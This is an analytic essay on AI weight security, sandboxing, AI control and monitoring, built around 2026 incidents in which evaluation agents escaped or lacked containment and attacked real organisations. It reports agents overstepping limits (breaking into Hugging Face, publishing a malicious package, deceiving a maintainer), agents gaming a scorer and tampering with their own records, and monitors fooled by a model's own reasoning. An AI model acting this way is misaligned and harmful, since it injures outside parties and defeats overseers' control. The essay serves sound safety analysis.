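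Encryption protects weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the processor. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it as the next step. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, would require the AI chip to block access from its host computer before decrypting anything. Current chips do not fully meet the draft's requirements, and manufacturers take years to add such features.

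Weight security also has to prevent tampering. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a prototype the company has built to check whether a model's outputs came from a particular set of weights. If someone secretly altered or replaced the payroll model, a check like this could expose the change even if no one had copied the weights.

### How much time a data cap buys

A frontier model's weights are much larger than its answers. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains how limiting outgoing traffic makes the weights harder to steal, because a thief has to move a huge file over a restricted connection, and the unusual traffic may reveal the theft.

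Suppose the payroll model has one trillion parameters and the company stores each in two bytes. The file is then 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the shortest possible time to copy it out is:

time = size of the file ÷ permitted rate

| Illustrative cap on outgoing data | Time to move 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

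These times assume that the thief uses the whole allowance. If they could use only a tenth of it without attracting attention, the theft would take about five years under the tightest cap. With the full allowance, a copy compressed to a quarter of the size would take 46 days under the same cap.

The cap is hard to set because it has to let the model's legitimate output through. At roughly four bytes per token, one megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens a second. That is plenty for a research team reading text, but a popular chat service might send 10 million tokens a second. Its cap would have to be at least 320 megabits per second, which is fast enough to copy the whole file out in 14 hours. RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits. Some called them incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others thought them both ineffective and ruinous to legitimate use. They may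 have disagreed because each side could be right about a different kind of system.

Unless a cap on outgoing data is very tight, it mainly gives the company time to notice a theft. In its February report, Anthropic claims only that its limits make theft slower and easier to detect. Thiergart and colleagues want a cap that works even if nobody notices. They would put every machine that touches the weights inside a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of the network with a hardware-enforced limit at its edge. To stay under the limit, the company could strip out the model's reasoning before sending its answers out of the enclave. Anything larger would travel on encrypted physical media. They concede in their draft that these rules might make it infeasible to train a model across several sites, because such training requires moving large amounts of data between them.

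The same restriction could also help inspectors enforce a limit on large training runs spread over many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose giving a group of chips fast connections to one another but slow ones to the outside. The chips could still run a trained model efficiently, but they could not usefully join such a training run.

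A cap does not stop a rival from distilling the model, because distillation needs only the model's answers, which the cap still allows out. Anthropic's threshold for a successful distillation attack is roughly 10,000 transcripts and a real improvement in the rival's model. RAND includes distillation in its study of weight theft, but distillation doesn't copy the weight file, so it isn't a failure of weight security under the definition used here. However, rud.is reports Anthropic's concern that closing off distillation and other easier routes makes stealing the weights more attractive.

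### Where the companies stand

According to the FAR.AI talk, companies do not publicly state their security levels. Jeffrey's informed guess in early 2024 was that most leading developers were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that each of the policies it examined promised protection against more sophisticated thieves as models became more dangerous. These promises concern future models and do not show what security any company has achieved.

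The ASL-3 protections that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 were meant to prevent weight theft by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that attack widely without singling out the company. They were not meant to stop states that target Anthropic specifically or about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has or can request access to the systems that process weights, which includes the employees best placed to steal the model.

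Anthropic kept these exclusions in its February 2026 report and said covering them would take more investment in security than it had yet made. According to rud.is, it added in August that no frontier developer met the standard needed to defend against nation states. On RAND's scale, Anthropic's stated aim is close to SL3 against outsiders but falls short against insiders, whom SL3 also covers. The effectiveness of the ten controls is also hard to judge from outside, because the August report redacts the caveats on six of them.

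A developer that rents computers must also trust the people who run them. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that corporate espionage teams at Amazon and Google, whose data centres Anthropic uses, could extract Claude's weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to their business and reputation. It infers this from Anthropic's own recommendations for data centres and does not allege a theft. Anthropic's ASL-3 report requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders, but the requirement does not show whether they have them.

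According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that the industry aim for SL4 and guard against insiders as senior as the chief executive. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had not put as much effort into physical security. It aims to complete most of a broader list of security improvements by July 2027.

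The SL5 draft, from a group that includes engineers from leading AI companies, is meant to enable developers to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. It focuses mainly on companies close to automating AI research, whose models would be an obvious target for foreign governments. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, the models most worth stealing will exist at least a year before the protection designed for them is ready.

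The cost of SL5 may widen the gap. Jeffrey guessed that it would take about a third of an AI company's budget, which would put any company that paid for it at a disadvantage against rivals that did not. Jeffrey therefore favoured a partnership with government, which also has experience defending against foreign intelligence services.

### When the model is the thief

An outside thief and a model that tries to copy itself both have to move the weights out of the network, although the thief must first break in. A single cap on outgoing data can therefore slow both. Thiergart and colleagues treat a self-exfiltrating model as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect much of the defence against states to work against it too, although their draft does not yet include measures specific to misaligned models.

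An agent does not normally have direct access to its own weights. The payroll agent's commands run in its sandbox, while the weights sit on the servers that generate its text. To copy the weights, it would have to leave the sandbox, reach those servers and move the file out of the company. Containment should prevent the first step, and weight security the other two. The SL5 draft builds in this separation by placing AI-run experiments in confined environments outside the Weight Enclaves.

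But unlike a thief, who wants only the weights, a model can do serious harm without moving them. In one case from Anthropic's August report, an agent working on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources deleted many other people's jobs, apparently by mistake. A limit on outgoing data would not have prevented this. Anthropic's February report also distinguishes self-exfiltration from a "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which a model keeps running without permission inside the company. Even if such a model had a complete copy of its weights, the copy might never reach the point where the cap applies.

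An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used "containment measures" for precautions against both the theft of a dangerous model and a model's escape during internal use. In April 2026, Anthropic listed weight security and sandboxing together as "blocking interventions". That grouping makes sense when assessing what a misaligned model might do, but it is less useful for deciding how to stop a thief, who works outside the sandbox.

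Legal texts also differ on whether self-exfiltration is a matter of security or of control. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI puts it under security, where it treats both models and people as possible insider threats and includes sandboxes among the precautions. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by internal or external parties, but it doesn't specify whether a model can be an internal party. It deals separately with the risk that a model evades its developer's control. Carlucci and colleagues add that both texts cover loss of control, but neither defines it completely enough to guide consistent oversight. A company could therefore report the same precaution as security under the EU code and as protection against loss of control under the California law.

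### Models whose weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, RAND sees no value in securing individual copies. If the payroll company had downloaded its model from the internet, a thief who stole the file would gain only what they could have downloaded themselves. But a version that the company had trained further on its own records might still be worth protecting. The company would also want to be sure that nobody had tampered with its copy.

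Containment works just as well for a public model, because a sandbox does not depend on who else has the weights. The company running the agent could also monitor it and hold its messages for approval. But the original developer can do none of this for copies that other people run. NTIA, an American government agency, notes that use and misuse are harder to monitor when a model's weights are open than when people can reach the model only through its developer's service. Some legal leverage may remain over the largest models, because their users are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which can receive takedown requests.

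### Two breaches in October 2026

In October 2026, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. The company said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or conversations, and that Cathedral had overstated the risk.

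This was a failure of ordinary information security, serious for anyone whose details were exposed, but not of weight security, because nobody copied or changed the weights. It is also not good evidence that the weights are safe. Companies separate their business systems from their most sensitive ones so that someone who breaks into the business systems can't reach the rest, and intruders who stop at the salary records have not tested that separation.

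In the other case, which involved an insider, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October who was accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested*. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, which are terabytes of numbers that a microphone could not have recorded.

A rival could also steal the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which are the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. A person can pass on some of these insights in a brief conversation or pick them up from a glance at a screen. A company can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but RAND considers insights far harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A rival that learned a valuable training method from a conversation or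 a screen would still have to pay for the training, but a cap on outgoing data would not have slowed the leak.

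## Which safeguard failed when models reached real systems in 2026

In three cases disclosed between 21 July and 4 August 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. These cases differ from Cathedral, whose researchers intended their agents to get into Anthropic's business systems.

All three cases happened during tests of hacking ability. In such a test, an agent has to break into software or a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. The testers usually switch off the filters that block dangerous requests to see what the model can do without them.

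Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had "escaped their sandbox". The phrase describes that case fairly well but the others poorly, because a mistake had left Anthropic's models with an open path to the internet, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access. The difference matters for a dispute about whether developers should chiefly guard against weak engineering, the model's own conduct, or slow detection.

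### OpenAI: a boundary that gave way twice

OpenAI ran its test, called ExploitGym, in sandboxes intended to cut each agent off from the internet and from the other agents. But the agents could still use an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet to fetch them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report published with it trace the problem to training runs in the spring.

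| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began leaving notes for one another on the package service | Nothing yet |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator rights over the service and probed the internal network | Received an alert, traced it to the test and let the test continue |
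| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Nothing yet |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing yet |
| 19–20 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

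Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected. OpenAI discovered its role only because agents had also attacked OpenAI's systems. That attack contributed nothing to the Hugging Face breach, and without it OpenAI might have taken considerably longer to find out.

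According to the outside review by Greenblatt and two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

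Most of this effort was unnecessary even for cheating. Greenblatt and colleagues found that the agents had a way to produce the right flag for any task within four hours. But the agents believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject flags obtained by cheating, so they broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

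The review is much more informative about the agents' conduct than about the safeguards, so OpenAI's own account is still the main evidence for what the safeguards did or failed to do. The investigators' terms excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July. Greenblatt and colleagues give the formal starting date as 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. There was so much material that they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, and they could not rule out that a model involved in the attack had misled them about it.

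### Anthropic: a boundary that was never in place

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. In August, Anthropic found the January incident, which brought the total to four incidents in seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

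All seven runs took place in environments built by Irregular, an outside partner. Anthropic believed the environments were offline and told Claude so in its instructions. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed for months, nor had the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July.

Claude's behaviour varied a good deal across the three incidents that Anthropic has studied in depth. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one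 at a security company whose credentials Claude then used. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

On 30 July, Anthropic considered these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). By September, it had concluded that the models were also misaligned. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned* quotes the company acknowledging both a failure of operational security and models that were not perfectly aligned.

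### AISI: access that the testers had granted

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked two simulated networks. AISI had left the internet open so that agents could download tools and the test would resemble an attack by a capable human. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but thought several attempts had come close to succeeding.

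The sandbox around AISI's own systems held, though no agent tried to break out of it. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But nobody had been watching the runs themselves, so by then agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days.

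Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models had no recorded cases in a combined 44 runs. These rates are less reliable than they appear, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

### The five safeguards in the three cases

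The standards in this table are the ones set out at the beginning for each safeguard.

| Safeguard | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Present, and agents crossed it | Planned but missing | Held around AISI's systems; internet open by choice |
| Capability restriction | Left out on purpose | Left out on purpose | Left out on purpose |
| AI control | Failed: serious harm came before any stop | Failed: serious harm came before any stop | Failed: outsiders stopped the worst attempt |
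| Runtime monitoring | General alerts only; staff let the test continue | Nothing live; discovery took months | General alert after up to three days; quick response |
| Weight security | No reported copying | No reported copying | Not at issue |

OpenAI's agents crossed a boundary when they reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the package service. But they built their first message board using shared credentials that OpenAI had given them for the service, a use nobody had foreseen. Repairing the flaws would not have prevented this harm, which came through a permitted opening, like the leak from Claude Cowork. Anthropic's case fits neither description, because the network had no barrier for Claude to cross and no rule for it to stay within. Containment still failed by the table's standard, because Claude got outside the intended limits.

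Capability restriction did not fail, because a test of hacking ability needs a model that can hack. But the cases show that withholding a model from the public does not prevent harm from internal tests. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for public release, and the attack came from a test inside the company that withheld it.

The verdict on AI control holds even though none of the investigators thinks these models were scheming to seize power. If models that were mainly trying to pass a test could do serious harm before anyone stopped them, a hostile model in the same position could have done at least as much. OpenAI already used one control technique, a second model that reviews risky actions, in its coding product, but had not applied it to the test. When OpenAI later ran this reviewer on records from the incident, it flagged many of the dangerous actions.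 AISI drew a lesson close to the assumption behind AI control, that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and reached stored secrets, but OpenAI does not list weights among the things they took. Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out. Afterwards, OpenAI encrypted the internal model's weights and restricted access to them, so that even its own researchers could not run the model. Weight security served here as a capability restriction, because it kept a dangerous model out of use.

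### What an agent can reach and what it may do

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, distinguishes what an agent can reach from what it is authorised to do. An egress control can restrict the payroll agent's reach to match its authority. Without one, the company relies on the agent to determine what it is authorised to do and stay within those limits.

In OpenAI's test, the agents were not permitted to use the internet and at first had no way to reach it, but they gained access. AISI gave its agents internet access for downloading tools. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm that summarised AISI's technical report, the institute did not explicitly tell them what they were prohibited from doing online. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the flag, so once Claude was online, its instructions gave no useful guidance on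 what it was authorised to do.

Opus 4.7 filled this gap by assuming that the real company was a legitimate target, partly because the exercise network could reach it. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the record with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. One of OpenAI's agents made a different mistake. It had recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation, even though the other agent had no more right to attack Hugging Face than it did.

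Clearer instructions might have helped with both mistakes, and Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. But instructions don't change what an agent can reach, so they are a poor substitute for a network rule when the agent has a strong reason to misread them. OpenAI's agents had been told to use only one weakness in the target software, and they worked for days on ways around that restriction.

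### The case for blaming the engineering

In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, Ross McKerchar regards the incidents as a failure of familiar defences. McKerchar repeats an earlier verdict that OpenAI's breach was "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and finds the same lessons in Anthropic's disclosure. On this view, the fundamentals security engineers have relied on for three decades still determine the outcome.

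Anthropic's case supports this reading most directly, because the company believes none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Checking the connection before the test would have been far easier than correcting the model's judgement. At OpenAI, many separate jobs shared one set of credentials, and the service agents could reach from inside the sandbox was connected to the outside. The rebuild closed the routes OpenAI knew about, but the agents found another within about a day of the tests restarting.

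OpenAI replies that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. This only partly excuses the failure, because developers usually layer defences to guard against undiscovered flaws. OpenAI now wants two independent layers of network isolation for its riskier work, which suggests that it accepts this point. It also requires virtual-machine sandboxes for that work, though a skilled model has since broken out of an ordinary virtual-machine sandbox.

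McKerchar's reading risks becoming true by definition, because after any breach someone can name a stricter boundary that would have prevented it. AISI's sandbox worked as designed, and agents still tried to deceive a real person. AISI had judged the risk of an open internet connection acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. That was a mistake about what the models would do, and a more carefully built sandbox with the same permissions would have made no difference. One can still call the open connection bad engineering, and AISI is now building finer network controls.

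*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), mostly a cryptographer's assessment of other people's arguments, faults OpenAI for doing nothing when an internal team saw the message board in May, and for answering the July outage with a quick repair that left a weeks-old flaw in the operating system. The second criticism is fair, but it explains less of the Hugging Face breach than it may seem to. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used a publicly known operating-system flaw against OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July. By then the attack on Hugging Face was over. Patching the flaw promptly might have protected OpenAI's cluster without protecting Hugging Face.

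The answer to the question in Green's title differs across the three cases. A sealed sandbox would have been enough for Anthropic's tests, which did not need the internet. It would also have been enough for OpenAI's if it had worked, but two versions failed. AISI could have sealed its test too, but only by giving up some of the realism it was trying to measure. In tests like AISI's, a sandbox can limit damage to the tester's own machines while doing little to protect strangers whom the agent can still contact.

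### The case for blaming the model's conduct

Anthropic first said that Claude had attacked real systems because it thought they were part of the exercise, as Claude often stated in its reasoning. But Anthropic came to believe that it had taken this reasoning too much at face value, and in a later assessment it identified two faults. "Biased reasoning" means interpreting evidence selectively to justify continuing. "Recklessness" means pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

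The evidence comes mainly from re-running the models from chosen points in the original records. In the Mythos 5 reruns, Anthropic made it progressively clearer that the internet was real. The model more readily acknowledged that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual commands without the history behind them. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the original was mid-task. The difference is hard to explain as simple ignorance, because the same model could interpret the evidence correctly when it had no stake in the answer.

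The internal research model, which behaved best, stopped its attack on its own, and in July Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging. When Anthropic later re-ran the model from points before it had stopped, the attack continued in most of the runs, so the model may have stopped by luck.

OpenAI also found misaligned conduct and identified four contributing patterns: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The seemingly impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. AISI had a similar problem in some runs, where faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But other agents in AISI's test behaved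 the same way even though they had everything they needed, so flawed tasks explain only part of the behaviour.

The agents' awareness of their own conduct also supports this reading. Greenblatt and colleagues found that the agents often recognised the attack as outside their task, and sometimes as unethical, but did not stop. Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% quickly joined in. A few refused, which shows that these models could refuse in the same environment.

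Commentators differ on how alarming this is. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes OpenAI for treating its problem as mostly prosaic when it is not. OpenAI's plan includes a good deal of alignment training, so this criticism applies more to the plan's emphasis than to its content. Anthropic considers the behaviour more severe than anything it had reported before, but sees it as a worse form of known faults rather than a new kind of misalignment. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempts to conceal evidence and no cooperation between agents. OpenAI's agents did cooperate, and some tampered with the record of their work to try to fool the automatic scorer.

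One of OpenAI's follow-up experiments complicates the argument about conduct. When OpenAI gave the models the standing instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products, their tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by up to a factor of 100. The missing instructions could therefore reasonably be called a missing safeguard, which would put the blame back on whoever set up the test. But the experiment also shows that the models needed such instructions, whereas a contractor hired to test one company's locks would not usually need a written warning against breaking into another company.

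### The case for blaming slow detection

More than six weeks passed between the first sightings at OpenAI in late May and the break-in at Hugging Face. The internal team had seen agents communicating on a message board and reaching the internet, the two things that mattered most. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not recognize the significance of this. When they rebuilt the package service, they erased the message board as a side effect, without understanding what it was for.

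The alert of 27 June suggests that better monitors alone would not have solved the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool noticed suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents that were using the message board to move through the network. The on-call staff then decided that the test did not need to stop. The monitor and the investigation had both worked, but the staff misjudged what to do next, much as Anthropic's reviewers did when they dismissed correct alerts about training environments.

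The on-call staff's response is partly understandable, because the agents were taking a hacking test and the alert concerned activity inside the research network, where some probing might have looked normal. AISI's staff had an easier decision a month later, because their alert showed data leaving the network and they quickly found malicious code in a public project. Still, AISI used only general security monitoring, which OpenAI also had, and ended every run within an hour. A company that can't afford elaborate monitors might get much of the benefit from a firm rule about when to stop a run.

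Late detection may also have made the model's behaviour worse. The internal research model was still in training while agents had the first message board and their unintended internet access. OpenAI found that probing of its infrastructure and serious unauthorised communication both increased over a training run that contributed to this model, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. If OpenAI had acted on what its team saw in May, it might have closed the openings before the model learned to look for them. The effect is uncertain because the agents had other opportunities to learn the same habits, but it means we can't simply treat the model's conduct and the late detection as separate causes.

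A model's reasoning can also mislead the monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the old incidents and found that the ones that block actions as they happen reliably catch this behaviour. A different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated. The model had convinced itself of this convenient conclusion and apparently wasn't trying to mislead the monitor.

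### Evidence that could settle the dispute

All the cases had several causes, so another description of what went wrong is unlikely to show which safeguard failed. Changing one safeguard at a time and observing the effect would be more useful.

OpenAI's experiment with its product instructions is a start, but it changed the instructions and the surrounding software together, and OpenAI calls the results preliminary. Even a hundredfold reduction, if it had applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, would have left seven, and it took only one to find the way in that hundreds of others then used. But a reduction might also have kept the message board from attracting so many agents. OpenAI could test this by repeating the experiment with groups of agents in an isolated copy of the original network.

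A second experiment could test whether the unsanctioned actions came from the models' conduct or from unclear authority. AISI could repeat its test with the same models and access, but with written limits on what the agents may do online. If the unsanctioned actions stopped, the missing instructions would be the better explanation, but if they continued, it would be hard not to blame the models. Anthropic's re-runs suggest that the result would depend on the model, since Opus 4.7 responded to clues about authorisation and Mythos 5 mostly ignored clues that its surroundings were real. The gap between 21% and 3% in AISI's figures also points to differences between models, because the institute gave them the same open internet.

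Counting attempts as well as escapes would help test the engineering explanation. As AISI found, containing a model that never tries to leave is very little evidence that a sandbox is secure. Anthropic has built simulated versions of its incidents and of part of OpenAI's. In a replica of Anthropic's own hacking exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If that rate keeps falling towards zero, developers may be able to rely more on models' conduct, but at 30% they still need a strong boundary. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rates may overstate how often they would act this way against a real target.

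The most useful evidence about detection is probably in OpenAI's internal records. They could show who saw the message board in late May, what those people understood and whom they told, and how many similar alerts the on-call staff received that month. If nearly all of those alerts were harmless, the decision of 27 June was an understandable mistake and the remedy is a more precise monitor. If such alerts were rare, the remedy is a different rule about stopping. The outside review did not cover these matters, which OpenAI says it is still examining. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader, giving the investigators transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and letting Anthropic's employees share confidential information with them.

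## How mixing the terms changes the measured investment in containment

The incidents of 2026 strengthened an older complaint that AI safety neglects containment. A forum post from early 2025 argues that discussion of AI safety usually centres on alignment, although containment is simpler and more intuitive. According to the post, alignment may have to be nearly perfect before anyone is safe, and could take decades at current levels of investment. The post adds that containment can improve gradually, and that even partial containment provides more time, during which a contained system could help with alignment research.

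Some evidence supports this. Hossain, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Containment Gap*, audited LangChain, AutoGPT and the OpenAI Agents SDK, three widely used kits for building agents, against six principles of containment. None complied without additions by the developer, even though developers increasingly use such agents in government services, healthcare triage and financial advice. But a kit is only part of a product. The payroll company could build its agent with LangChain and run it in a virtual machine. So the audit shows that the kits leave containment to their users, but not how many users add it. Prasakis's small survey of coding-agent users suggests that many do not.

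A critic who calls containment neglected needs to know how much people already invest in it. The amount depends on what counts as containment, and writers disagree about that widely enough to change the answer.

### One word for different kinds of work

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. They define containment measures as information-security controls that prevent model theft or self-exfiltration, so the term mostly covers weight security. Amazon got the highest containment score, 74%, for nearly three pages of detail on its security, including the encryption standards it uses. Anthropic and OpenAI got 40%, Meta 10%, and xAI and Naver zero. The containment thresholds in these policies are also about security. The technology company G42 scored 90%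 for its thresholds. Under its policy, outsiders should be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights or sensitive data. Google DeepMind scored 75%, partly for referring to RAND's security levels.

Amazon's 74% is a very misleading measure of its sandboxes. The definition inflates a total for containment by including nearly all of weight security. It also lowers the total by excluding most of what a sandbox does, such as preventing an agent from deleting tax records, because those actions don't involve copying weights.

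The sandbox doesn't fit well under the other headings either. "Deployment measures" prevent misuse, for example with filters or usage monitoring. "Assurance processes" provide evidence of safety where the other measures are not enough, and they include AI control as one kind of argument that such evidence can support. A company could build an excellent sandbox for its agents and score little higher in any category, unless the sandbox also stopped a model from copying itself out. The scores also reflect what companies have written down, which Stelling and colleagues warn may differ from what the companies do.

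*When the Agent Is the Adversary* (Mitchell, 2026) uses a much wider definition, dividing current containment approaches into alignment training, sandboxing, interception of an agent's tool calls, and audit systems. Sandboxing is clearly containment. Intercepting a tool call could be containment, if a fixed rule blocks the call, or runtime monitoring, if a person or a model judges each one. Audit systems are monitoring. Alignment training enforces no boundary, and because it is one of the largest areas of safety research, including it inflates the total more than any other choice discussed here.

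Mitchell uses a broad category to examine how each measure would fail if the agent were an adversary, and developers do rely on training to keep agents within limits. The breadth becomes a problem when someone reuses the category to measure investment in containment. Mitchell sets out five requirements for containment and finds that no publicly described system meets them all. This is weaker evidence of neglect than it may appear, because at least three of the five are forms of monitoring: inferring an agent's intent from a sequence of actions, checking that the containment mechanisms are intact, and watching for departures from normal behaviour. A company with an excellent boundary but none of these monitors would fail to meet the requirements. Mitchell also discloses patents that address several of the requirements, which is a reason to ask whether all five are necessary.

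*Containment Verification* (2026) distinguishes safety methods by the component they act on, which Mitchell does not do. Alignment training acts on the AI, while sandboxing acts on the layer between the AI and everything outside it. The paper then sets out to prove that this layer contains the AI. The formal model represents the AI as a procedure with an empty body, so the proof can't rely on anything about its training, abilities or motives and has to cover every action of the permitted types. The model doesn't cover flaws in the kernel or the hardware, for which the paper still relies on an ordinary sandbox.

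This is containment in the strict sense, but a reader could also reasonably file the paper under AI control, because a proof that assumes nothing about the AI also covers a hostile one. If two people each count the paper under their own heading and then add their totals, they count it twice.

Labels can raise or lower the measured investment in containment, as two designs for supervising agents show. *MI9* (2025), a scheme for governing agents while they run, includes "graduated containment", in which the system scores an agent's violations and chooses a level of intervention to match. This is the response step of runtime monitoring, much like the freezing and pausing that *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* calls containment, so counting it overstates the total. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) starts from the premise that the environment needs defending from the agent, and proposes limits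 that the agent cannot reach from inside its own runtime. This is close to containment in the standard sense, but the paper's subtitle calls it "execution-time AI alignment", so a title search for "containment" would miss it and a count of alignment research would probably include it.

The forum post in favour of more containment also mixes the terms. It uses "containment" for isolating an AI physically and informationally, chiefly with an air gap. But it cites Redwood Research's 2023 paper on AI control to support the claim that a contained but misaligned AI could still do useful work. In that paper's experiments, a weaker trusted model and a limited amount of human labour checked the work of a stronger model. Because the safety came from this checking, the results provide little evidence about whether an air gap would hold or how useful a system behind one would be.

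The citation inflates the evidence for containment and weakens the complaint that alignment gets most of the attention. If AI control counts as containment, then containment already has an active research community, with a conference that drew 200 people in April 2026. If it does not count, the post loses its supporting paper. The post's argument therefore depends on counting control research as containment in the citation but excluding it from the complaint.

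When "containment" is used in its broadest sense, no measurement could settle the question of investment. According to Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, every commercial lab, start-up and government needs to be constantly engaged in "a project of alignment and containment". Nearly any safety spending would then count as investment in containment, and the total would still look tiny compared with the task.

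### Papers at three conferences

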